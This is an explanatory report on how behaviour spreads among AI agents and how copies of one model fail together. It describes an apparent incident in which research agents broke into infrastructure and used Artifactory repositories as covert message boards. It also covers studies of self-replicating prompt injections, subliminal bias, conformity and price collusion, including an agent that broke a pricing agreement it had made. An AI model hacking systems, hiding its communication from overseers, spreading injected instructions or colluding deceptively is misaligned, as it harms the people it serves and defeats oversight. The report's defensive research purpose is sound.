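OpenAI ran the models without the classifiers its products use to block dangerous hacking work, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It also did not monitor the agents' written reasoning in these tests. The incident therefore provides little evidence about how agents behave when they are both isolated and closely watched.

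Other alarms were working. OpenAI's own report shows that one internal team noticed activity on the board in late May. This contradicts Anderson, who wrote before the two investigations appeared that OpenAI had cleared the first board without detecting it. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. After the failure of 4 July, responders found and repaired the break-in, but the leaders of incident response did not yet know of the board or understand why the contact mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

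OpenAI then disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and soon removed Artifactory from its research containers. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. High-risk agents must now run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of written reasoning to training and evaluation runs, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. It expects staff to pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

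To address the mistake of 27 June, OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the use of unauthorised channels among the models' misaligned actions, but the technical report says that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, and OpenAI does not want to stop it altogether. The company plans to train its models to be harder to manipulate through channels they cannot verify.

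The company says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that judgement after the incident, when it already knew the signs. It also reports that, in preliminary tests, agents were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when given the instructions and software from its products. Those tests measured break-ins, but the first message board began without one.

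The new design keeps at least one shared service, a store of saved internet pages that high-risk agents may use when a particular job requires it. If one agent can see what another has requested from the store, the two again have a way to communicate.

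## How one agent's behaviour spreads to others

An agent can ignore a note left by another agent, but in the Hugging Face incident many did not. Their reasoning suggested that they were influenced at once by assignments, a false rumour about the scorer, and the knowledge that peers were already attacking. An operator who wants to limit such influence has to know which kind is involved, because false reports can still spread when the operator restricts who may give orders, and checking reports doesn't stop agents from copying bad behaviour.

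### Four routes of influence

Suppose the ticket company now runs five deployers, and one releases new code without running the payment tests. Other agents could have influenced it in four ways.

- **Following an instruction.** The coder tells the deployer to skip the tests, and it complies.
- **Believing a report.** The coder writes that the tests have already passed. The deployer receives no order, but it decides on the basis of false information.
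- **Copying an example.** The release log shows that another deployer skipped the tests, and this one does the same.
- **Conforming to a majority.** The log shows that all four other deployers skip the tests. One example would not have changed this deployer's behaviour, but four do.

The company can find out which it was by replaying the situation many times, changing one thing at a time, and checking whether the deployer goes back to running the tests.

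| What the company changes | Likely route if the deployer now runs the tests |
|---|---|
| The coder's message gives the same facts but no order | Instruction |
| The deployer also sees the real test results, which show failures | Report |
| The log no longer shows any deployer skipping the tests | Example or majority |
| The log shows one deployer skipping the tests instead of four | Majority |

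The company needs all four comparisons, since one alone can mislead. For instance, a deployer that was following an order might also stop when it sees failed tests. Examples are the hardest to classify because they carry information. A colleague that skips the tests may know that they are broken. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by making the choice arbitrary, so that an agent can learn nothing about the right answer from what others choose.

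An operator who has only the records and cannot replay the run can use a statistical test proposed by Riedl (2025) in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. The test distinguishes agents that merely happen to change in step from a group with real structure across its members. It does not show how behaviour spread from one agent to another.

### A simple model of spread

How far a behaviour travels depends on how many agents each adopter reaches and how readily those agents take it up. The simplest model multiplies the two:

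R = n × p

Here n is the number of other agents that one adopter reaches, p is the chance that each of them adopts the behaviour, and R is the expected number of new adopters per adopter. Epidemiologists use R in the same way for infections.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing a behaviour to each agent it can reach. If 100 agents can all reach one another, R, the average number of agents that adopt the behaviour directly from one agent, is 99 × 0.05 = 4.95. Dividing the agents into separate cells of 10 reduces R to 9 × 0.05 = 0.45.

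Each round of adopters is, on average, R times as large as the one before, so outbreaks tend to grow when R is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. At R = 4.95, the first adopter leads to about five more, those five lead to about 25, and the next round would exceed the number of agents available. At R = 0.45, the next three rounds average 0.45, 0.20 and 0.09 agents, and the average outbreak involves fewer than two agents, including the first. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same threshold in terms of contacts. An idea tends to spread exponentially if each agent interacts with more than 1/p others, where p is the chance that an interaction passes the idea on. If p is 5%, that means more than 20 others.

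Small cells therefore help only if they stay separate. If each adopter in a cell of 10 can also reach 12 agents elsewhere through a shared file, n rises from 9 to 21 and R rises to 1.05, which is back above the threshold of 1.

The calculation also gives only averages, and actual outcomes vary considerably by chance. In a cell of 10, there is a 63% chance that the first adopter persuades nobody, but occasionally it will persuade several. The calculation assumes that each agent responds independently. If the agents are copies of one model, a message that persuades one may well persuade the rest, so the outcome could be closer to nearly all or almost none of them adopting the behaviour than to a steady 5%.

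The value of p can fall as a message becomes garbled from one agent to the next, or rise as more agents adopt a behaviour and the rest conform. Agents can also drop a behaviour and warn others against it. Anderson distinguishes spread between agents from spread caused by a shared environment, which needs no chain of adopters because many agents read the same web page or code and each reacts to it directly.

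### Trusting too much and too little

In August 2026 Anthropic published two experiments on belief. The first measures how well an agent copes with a source that sometimes lies. The agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it cannot see. Its only information comes from four scripted scouts, which each report part of the truth. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Nobody tells the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlap, so a false one eventually contradicts a true one.

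As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic compared the models with two fixed strategies: trusting every report, and ignoring a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the best possible result.

The second experiment is the group decision described earlier, a hidden-profile task in which the decisive facts are scattered among the members. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model, and only groups of Mythos 5 agents usually chose correctly. For a group to succeed, an agent has to recognise that a fact only it knows is important and share it, and the others have to give that fact more weight than the apparent consensus. Anthropic compares the result with human groups, whose members often keep such facts to themselves or stop pressing them once the group seems to agree.

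Making agents more sceptical would help them resist the lying scout but hurt them in the hidden-profile task. An agent that accepts a claim only when a second source confirms it would do well among the scouts, because the reports overlap and the lies lack support. In the hidden-profile task, the same agent would reject the decisive facts, since only one member knows each of them. A more trusting agent would accept those facts, but it would also believe the lying scout.

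Agents therefore need to base their trust on the source and the situation. Anthropic points to human institutions that help people do this. Courts discount testimony from people with a stake in the result but protect a lone witness, and concern for reputation discourages lying. Agents have few equivalent institutions. According to Anthropic, every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but the models did not act on this unless prompted.

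False beliefs can also become shared memories. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) introduced a benchmark for this effect and found that nearly all the agents tested were highly vulnerable to it. They were most susceptible on ambiguous or specialised subjects, where an agent has little knowledge of its own to check what the others report.

### Agreement without a reason

In the hidden-profile task, an agent that follows the majority may be conforming, or it may have concluded that the majority is probably right. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia removed the second possibility by giving agents a choice with no right answer in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026).

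Each agent started with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. The researchers then picked one agent at a time, showed it the current choices of all the others and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the prompts never told the agents to agree or to follow the majority. In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while agents running the weaker Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

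The behaviour of nearly all the models fits one formula:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

P is the probability that an agent chooses the first option. The group's average opinion, m, ranges from −1, when everyone prefers the second option, to +1, when everyone prefers the first. The only number that differs between models is β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. When β = 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option.

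If a group is split 60 to 40 and β is 0.5, the next agent picks the more popular option 55% of the time, so the lead tends to shrink. If β is 1, the figure is 60% and the lead roughly holds. If β is 3, it is 77% and the lead grows. As in the spread model, the threshold is 1, and a group with a higher β drifts towards a common choice instead of staying disordered.

Unanimity requires a higher β than that, because in a large group at least one agent nearly always chooses differently. The β needed for full agreement is about half the natural logarithm of the group's size (roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000). For most models, β also falls as the group grows. Each model therefore has a critical group size above which full agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, although they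 ran GPT-4 Turbo only once at that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the level needed for full agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers found that the critical size rose steeply with a model's ability, so newer models may well agree in larger groups. But the task was extremely simple. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) had earlier examined how conventions arise among language models.

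Conformity does more harm when one option is wrong. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, mentions two follow-up preprints which suggest that following the majority can lead models to incorrect answers and unsafe values. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that aligning each agent individually does not guarantee that the group will be safe.

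An operator who divides 100 agents into cells of 10 makes it harder for a behaviour to spread across the whole system, but may also make each cell more uniform. When De Marzo and colleagues put 150 Llama agents together and let them split whenever they disagreed, the agents kept splitting until the groups were small enough to agree.

### The Flag Game

Most real decisions lie between these two experiments, because there is a right answer and each agent has some evidence about it. Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), at Harvard and NTT Research, built a test of this kind in *Flag Game*. The computer picks a national flag and shows each agent only a small piece of it. The agents guess the country, exchange guesses and guess again. Some pieces identify the country, while others fit several. A red and white piece of the French flag, for example, could also come from Peru's.

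The researchers varied how the agents communicate. In the pairwise version, one agent at a time sends its guess to another. In the broadcast version, every agent sees all current guesses. In a third version, a manager reads the agents' reports and gives the final answer without seeing any piece of the flag.

When copies of GPT-4o played pairwise games to identify a flag's country, accuracy rose with group size up to 16 agents and then fell. Small groups often agreed on the wrong country. Large groups rarely did, but they increasingly split between the right country and a plausible alternative. In one game with the French flag, 4 agents lacked decisive evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

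Pavlova and Tanaka explain the change with a simple model in which agents with decisive evidence keep their view and the rest copy whomever they hear. Suppose 30% of the pieces of evidence clearly point to the right country and 10% clearly but wrongly point to a rival. A group of 4 has a 24% chance of containing no agent with decisive evidence for the right answer, in which case it may settle on a false one. A group of 16 almost certainly contains such agents and has fewer than two misled ones on average. A group of 64 nearly always contains several of both, and because neither side gives way, both keep winning over undecided agents.

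This explains the shift from false agreement to division, but does not by itself explain the peak in accuracy. Pavlova and Tanaka also chose the model's settings partly to match the trends they had seen, so its good fit to those trends is only weak confirmation. They regard a split as less dangerous than a false consensus, because some members of a divided group still hold the correct answer and the group can correct itself.

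They also tested conformity directly by fixing what an agent could see and changing only the mix of reports in its memory. When the visible piece of the flag identified the country beyond doubt, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 kept to the right answer however many reports contradicted it, but Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned it as contrary reports accumulated.

Instructions on how to treat other agents' reports made a large difference too. In broadcast games, where each agent could see the whole range of opinion, prompts that encouraged agents to take account of their peers raised the average share that ended on the right answer from 54% to 81%. In pairwise games, where each agent heard from one peer at a time, agents performed best with moderate encouragement, because stronger encouragement led them to amplify one another's mistakes.

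A correction has less effect in a larger group. In Pavlova and Tanaka's game, one agent in eight received a more informative piece of the German flag. Accuracy improved by 40% on average in groups of 8, but by only about 17% in groups of 128. An operator trying to correct a false belief by informing a few agents therefore has a better chance before the group grows. However, Pavlova and Tanaka caution that their game is a toy model and does not support conclusions about agents in real use.

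### Instructions that spread themselves

The spread model applies most directly to an instruction that tells each recipient to pass it on. Anderson traces research on such self-spreading prompt injections back at least to work by Lee and Tiwari in 2024. In several early demonstrations, agents drew on a shared memory that stored incoming text word for word, so the software did the copying. Papadopoulos and colleagues asked whether agents would also spread ideas by persuading each other in ordinary messages. They call an idea that spreads this way a mind virus.

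The first test used a team of six coding agents. One had instructions to promote a cause and could only send messages. The other five had programming work to do. Some causes were harmless, such as whale welfare, and others were harmful, such as AI supremacy over humans. The researchers had a language model rewrite the instructions over many generations and kept the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the cause at the end.

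Harmless causes spread in nearly all the models. The cause of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Spread also dropped sharply when the first agent could reach the team only through one intermediary.

A second test used longer chains. Two agents met briefly, and the researchers then erased their contexts, so an idea survived only if an agent had saved it to a file. Broad ideologies often changed as they spread. For example, a message about the rights of AI became a vaguer call for agents to remember one another. Instructions to perform a specific action changed less, because the most successful versions included a request to copy them exactly.

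Agents that saved such an instruction in the file that the software loads at the start of every session passed it on in 55% of later meetings. The rate was 17% for agents that saved it in another file, mostly because they never brought the subject up again. In the spread model, an agent of the first kind needs to meet about two others to keep the instruction spreading, and an agent of the second kind about six. An operator can make the first kind rarer by not letting agents edit their own standing instructions.

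These rates are for messages that the researchers had optimised for models they knew to be fairly susceptible, in an environment where agents had little else to do. Agents with tasks were more likely to forget to pass the instruction on, and agents that believed they were on a social network were more suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the instruction even when it was the first agent to have it, and warned the other agent instead. General ability was a poor guide to resistance, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible in these chains as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

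The most effective defence was a short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions. It stopped the spread almost completely, even after the researchers tried to develop messages to overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the other agent to remove the unwanted instruction from its files. Unlike isolation, which lowers R by reducing the number of agents reached, a warning lowers the chance of adoption and leaves useful communication open.

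Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but currently limited. Their method failed to produce a message that spread through posts on a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for agents. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts but no evidence of great success. They also note that an attacker often does not need an idea that spreads, because a single hijacked agent may already give access to the machine that all the agents share.

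That could change as companies give agents separate roles and permissions. An outsider might be able to write only to the ticket company's customer-service agent, and would then need a message that other agents would pass along to the deployer. Anderson also cautions that the experiments may have failed to spread ideas widely because it is hard to simulate the ideas that would arise in a real group of agents.

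### Influence without a visible message

A warning or filter can work because the agent or monitor can recognise the unwanted idea. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied an influence that is harder to recognise, in which text about one thing shifts some language models' preferences about something unrelated. For instance, a fondness for a particular three-digit number can make a model more likely to name a lion as its favourite animal. The receiving agent reads no instruction, report or example about lions, so the influence fits none of the four routes.

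The researchers told the first of six agents to favour such a number and to share its enthusiasm. Each agent talked only to the next in line. The researchers then asked every agent for its favourite animal, and discarded the rare conversations in which the target animal had come up. To control for the effect of talking about any number, they compared the answers with those given after conversations about randomly chosen numbers. Averaged over ten selected numbers, the first agent named the lion 20 times as often as in the comparison, and the sixth agent about twice as often. The effect was significant at the sixth agent for only three of the ten animals tested.

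The effects on truthfulness were much smaller. The researchers used numbers that made the model slightly more or slightly less accurate on 684 questions about common misconceptions. The average gap in accuracy between the two groups was 1 percentage point for the first agent in a chain of three and 0.4 points for the third. Talking about numbers of either kind had a larger effect, with the third agent scoring about 74%, compared with 78.7% for the model under ordinary conditions. A later version of *Thought Virus* replaces "Viral Misalignment" in the subtitle with "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which describes these results better.

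The experiments used small, older models. The link between a number and an animal also differs from model to model, so a group of different models would be less exposed. The messages praised the number openly, so a monitor could notice something odd even if it could not tell what the number was for. But a filter for harmful content would find none, and Weckbecker and colleagues argue that rewording the messages would not remove the bias either. A general warning about persuasive ideas may not help when there is no explicit idea for the agent to reject.

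### Observations in a live system

All of these experiments used simplified settings. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed agents under more natural conditions in February 2026, in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents, running on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, their own email accounts, lasting memory, control of a virtual machine and access to Discord, a chat service. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

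The failures that Shapira and colleagues list include unsafe practices that passed from one agent to another and defamatory claims that agents shared. This shows that bad behaviour can spread between agents outside a purpose-built simulation. The researchers looked for single examples of each weakness and did not measure how often it occurred. People also started most of the agents' actions, which makes it harder to separate one agent's influence on another from the researchers' influence.

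The set-up made the agents easier to influence than necessary. They ran on OpenClaw, a widely used framework whose security advice is to keep untrusted people out of an agent's chat channels, but the researchers deliberately let such people in. They also let every agent rewrite its own operating instructions, so anything an agent picked up in conversation could end up in the instructions it read at every later step.

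## Why separated copies of one model still act alike

Every kind of influence described so far needs a channel, so an operator can block it by closing that channel. But agents can also behave alike because the same cause acts on each of them separately, and isolating them doesn't remove that cause.

Suppose the ticket company has two reviewers, copies of one model on separate machines with no shared notes. Both approve code that charges customers twice if they double-click the payment button. Neither reviewer influenced the other, but they share several things that could explain the mistake:

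- **Weights**, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its responses. The model may tend to overlook this kind of flaw.
- **Instructions.** Both prompts may tell the reviewer to read only the lines that changed, while the flaw depends on an older line.
- **Tools.** Both may run the same test program, which never clicks twice.
- **Surroundings.** A comment in the code may wrongly claim that the bank rejects duplicate charges, and both reviewers believe it.

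This is correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake because they share a cause. Anderson thinks AI developers underestimate this risk.

Agents that fail in the same way can look like they are colluding, but colluding agents respond to each other. The company can check for such a response by changing what one reviewer does and watching the other. If the two had an understanding to approve everything, replacing one with a strict human might make the other more careful. If they only share a blind spot, the remaining reviewer will keep missing the flaw. By this test, sellers that match each other's public prices are responding to each other, even if they never exchange a message.

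### How much extra reviewers help

Companies often add reviewers in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If each of k reviewers misses a flaw with probability p, and their misses are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is p^k. Three such reviewers that each miss 10% of flaws would together miss 0.1%.

Now suppose that with probability c a shared cause gives all the reviewers the same outcome. They then act as a single reviewer and miss the flaw with probability p. Otherwise they judge independently. The chance that all of them miss it is:

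c·p + (1 − c)·p^k

For p = 0.1, k = 3 and c = 0.3, this is 0.03 + 0.0007, or about 0.031, which is 31 times the figure for independent reviewers.

| Reviewers | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss the flaw, if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0% |

The second reviewer helps a lot, but later ones add almost nothing, because no number of reviewers can bring the result below c·p. To go lower, the company has to make the reviewers less alike, which reduces c, or better at the job, which reduces p.

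Testing one reviewer at a time cannot reveal c, because each reviewer misses 10% of flaws whatever c is. To measure c, the company has to give several reviewers the same code with known flaws and compare which flaws each one misses. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses the same common-cause model and notes that the shared-outcome probability equals the correlation between any two agents' results.

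Some real agents may share a blind spot that others lack, in which case comparing reviewers in pairs is not enough. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) constructs two groups of three agents with the same individual success rates and the same overlap between every pair. All three agents succeed together 39% of the time in one group and 33% in the other. A company that relies on a panel should therefore count how often the whole panel is wrong.

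Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured how often copies that had no contact failed on the same tasks. Three workers separately received the same retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy, and ordinary software scored their answers. Two always ran the same small Mistral model. When at least one of these two failed, both failed in 83% to 85% of cases, so the second copy rarely succeeded where the first had failed.

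Some of this overlap comes from the tasks, because unrelated models can also fail the same hard task. To isolate the effect of the model, the researchers replaced the third worker's Mistral model with one from Google. That worker's overlap with a Mistral worker fell from 83% to about 64%, so sharing a model increased the overlap, but most of it remained without that.

### The same choice at the same time

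Copies also make similar choices when there is no right answer. In an early version of one experiment, Anthropic asked 30 agents running the same model to build a game together, all starting at once. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

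Similar strategies can do more damage than a shared name, which is easy to fix. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. When Anthropic had agents play the game repeatedly, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. These agents could talk to each other, so the result does not show what isolated copies would do.

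In another experiment, which comes closer to isolation, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Frequent requests may work for an agent with the queue to itself, but they fail when every agent sends them. Anthropic reports these figures for only one run and does not compare them with results from a group of different models, which might also have flooded the queue.

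Similarity can also be useful. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of one model in simple games. When both players gained by choosing the same action, the copies tended to do so without agreeing on it first. But they often made the same choice even when they needed to choose differently, because both reasoned the same way from the same information.

Predicting what other agents will do doesn't always help agents coordinate. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a task in which agents must independently pick the same target. An agent that tries to predict an identical teammate only repeats its own reasoning, so it learns nothing that helps it choose. Prediction did help when agents had to pick different targets, because even a rough guess about where the others would go gave an agent a reason to go elsewhere.

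### Different models with the same wrong answers

Shared weights are only part of the problem, so a company may not solve it by buying its reviewer models from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

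Two accurate models often agree because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions both models got wrong and counted how often the models gave the same wrong answer.

| Source of questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 points on Helm. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on the Hugging Face questions. Accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

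These shared errors affect any system in which one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues had a model judge other models' answers, it overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

The comparison with random guessing probably overstates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two unrelated models may both choose the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. The pairs still shared more errors than these estimates predicted, but the excess was modest, averaging roughly 0.09 to 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

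Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The vote gave weak models the same weight as strong ones, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

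Mistakes overlap less in some kinds of work. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Of 150 passages with at least one major error, 132 had a major error from only one model. However, the researchers judged only the translations that differed most from reference translations, fewer than half of the total for those passages, so they may have missed some shared errors.

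### What happens when operators mix models

The evidence for mixing models is strongest in programming, where engineers have long tried to gain reliability by running several versions of a program and taking a vote on their outputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran an experiment with 27 human programmers and found that versions written separately often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, testing 48 programs on a million inputs. The agents used various models and wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

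Majority voting still helped, since a single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a group of three failed on 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared groups built from one model with mixed groups. Overall, voting achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when all the versions came from the same model.

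Using a different model matters more than using one from a different company. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that replacing one copy of a Mistral model with a different Mistral model reduced shared failures, but using a Google model instead brought no consistent further reduction. They tested only one replacement from each company, and both were small models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests a likely reason is that companies train on much of the same public material and sometimes start from the same base models. It recommends measuring the correlation between models' failures directly, and again after each model update.

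Tieman and Markou offer a way to choose models before such a test. They put two models' answers to the same open-ended questions through a file-compression program, which saves more space when the texts share patterns. Pairs whose answers shared fewer patterns also made fewer of the same mistakes on other tasks. The link was weak but had the same direction on all ten sets of questions. Anderson recommends that, at a minimum, a monitor come from a different model family than the agents it watches.

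The benefit can disappear when the agents work together. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had one agent write code and four others review it over five rounds. The overall rate of security flaws fell by up to half, but certain flaws became more common in code that the reviewers considered ready to use. Several of these flaws recurred in groups running different models, and using one model to write and another to review did not remove the problem. The agents saw each other's feedback, so influence between them may have contributed, but it cannot explain why separate groups with different models missed the same flaws.

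### Varying prompts, chance and timing

An operator who has to use one model can try to vary everything else. Nogueira and colleagues tried three styles of prompt and five programming languages, and both mattered much less than the choice of model. In Ganesh and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with different roles, such as security and readability, still missed the same flaws. The agents in these tests had different instructions but worked on the same problem. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because their backgrounds and contexts will differ, but it has not tested this.

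Running the same agent several times is another option, since a model's answers are partly random, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows why this has limited value. When copies of a model estimated unknown quantities, the random parts of their errors were almost unrelated, so averaging could remove them. However, each model also had a typical error on each question, which averaging did not remove because all the copies shared it.

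Chance is more useful when agents only need to do different things. According to *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026), identical agents with identical information provably cannot get the best result in some games without random numbers. A random delay before each request might likewise have eased the pressure on Anthropic's queue.

Researchers do not appear to have tested staggered starts directly. A later start could have prevented the identical branch names, because an agent that finds a name taken will probably choose another. But this works only if the later agent can see what earlier agents did, which requires a channel between them. Two fully isolated reviewers would miss the double charge whether they read the code at the same time or a week apart. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but this also gives up isolation.

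Some shared causes lie outside the agents. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the written specification. If the ticket company's specification doesn't cover double-clicks, reviewers from different developers may all approve the faulty code. Correcting the specification will then help more than adding another reviewer.

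## Collusion between competing agents in markets

Two ticket sellers whose agents run the same model may set the same price without either agent responding to the other. If the agents respond to each other and the price ends up above the competitive level, economists suspect collusion. Because the agents belong to rival companies, neither company can isolate the other's agent. Both companies also gain at their customers' expense when their agents stop competing.

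### Explicit and tacit collusion

In explicit collusion, competitors communicate and agree, for instance on a minimum price or on who serves which customers. In tacit collusion, they get a similar result without an agreement, by observing each other's actions. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own.

High prices alone don't prove collusion. Costs may have risen, or a pricing program may set prices badly. In an experiment reported in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the prices of four competing agents running GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, drifted above the level a monopolist would choose. The agents lost so many customers that they earned none of the extra profit a monopoly would have brought. The test for collusion is whether the other agents react when one changes its behavior.

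Researchers studying pricing programs often use a looser definition. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, count as collusion any result above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. A finding of "algorithmic collusion" in this sense does not by itself show that the agents punish price cuts.

### When collusion pays

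Suppose n companies sell identical concert tickets, and customers always buy the cheapest. If the companies set prices only once, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price falls to cost and nobody makes a profit. Economists call this kind of price-setting contest Bertrand competition.

The calculation changes if the companies compete every day. Let M be the group's total daily profit at the monopoly price, the price that maximizes that profit. If all n companies charge it, each earns M/n a day. A company that charges one cent less wins every customer and earns almost M that day, but the others then sell at cost from then on, so it earns no further profit.

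The choice depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. Sharing the monopoly profit forever is worth

M/n + δM/n + δ²M/n + … = M / (n(1 − δ))

Undercutting is worth M once. Sharing is at least as good if M / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ M, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

For three sellers, the discount factor has to be at least 0.67. If M is $900 and δ is 0.8, each seller's share of $300 a day is worth $1,500, which is more than the $900 it could take now by undercutting. If δ is 0.5, the share is worth only $600, so undercutting is more profitable. Eight sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.875, because each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by taking the whole market.

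In practice, sellers are usually patient enough to collude. A company that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's and changes its prices daily has a daily discount factor of about 0.9997. By the formula, that is high enough to sustain collusion among more than 3,000 sellers. A group that large would have much more trouble agreeing on a price and noticing who had undercut it.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give a more general condition, which also covers products that differ:

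δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

D is a seller's profit on the day it undercuts, C its daily profit from colluding, and P its daily profit once the others punish it. With D = M, C = M/n and P = 0, this becomes the condition above. Keppo and colleagues also analyze the case where a price cut may go unnoticed. If we apply their reasoning to the ticket sellers, the threshold for three sellers rises from 0.67 to 0.80 when the others notice a cut only half the time.

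These conditions determine whether a high price can last, but not how sellers reach it. If sellers are patient enough, many prices above cost could last, and each seller has to guess which one the others have in mind. Communication lets them name a price instead of guessing, divide up customers, and explain an accidental price cut before it starts a price war.

Even when agents can communicate, each can still gain by breaking a price agreement. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a simulated vending business in which three agents each bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. The agent running GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. If customers always choose the cheapest machine, undercutting by one cent nearly triples its profit, because it earns 64 cents on every bottle sold instead of 65 cents on a third of them.

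The theory also assumes that nobody knows which day is the last. If everyone knew, they would all undercut on that day, because no one could punish them afterwards. They would then have no reason to keep prices high the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the agreement would fail from the start. Experimenters therefore usually don't tell the agents how long the game will last.

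### From learning algorithms to language models

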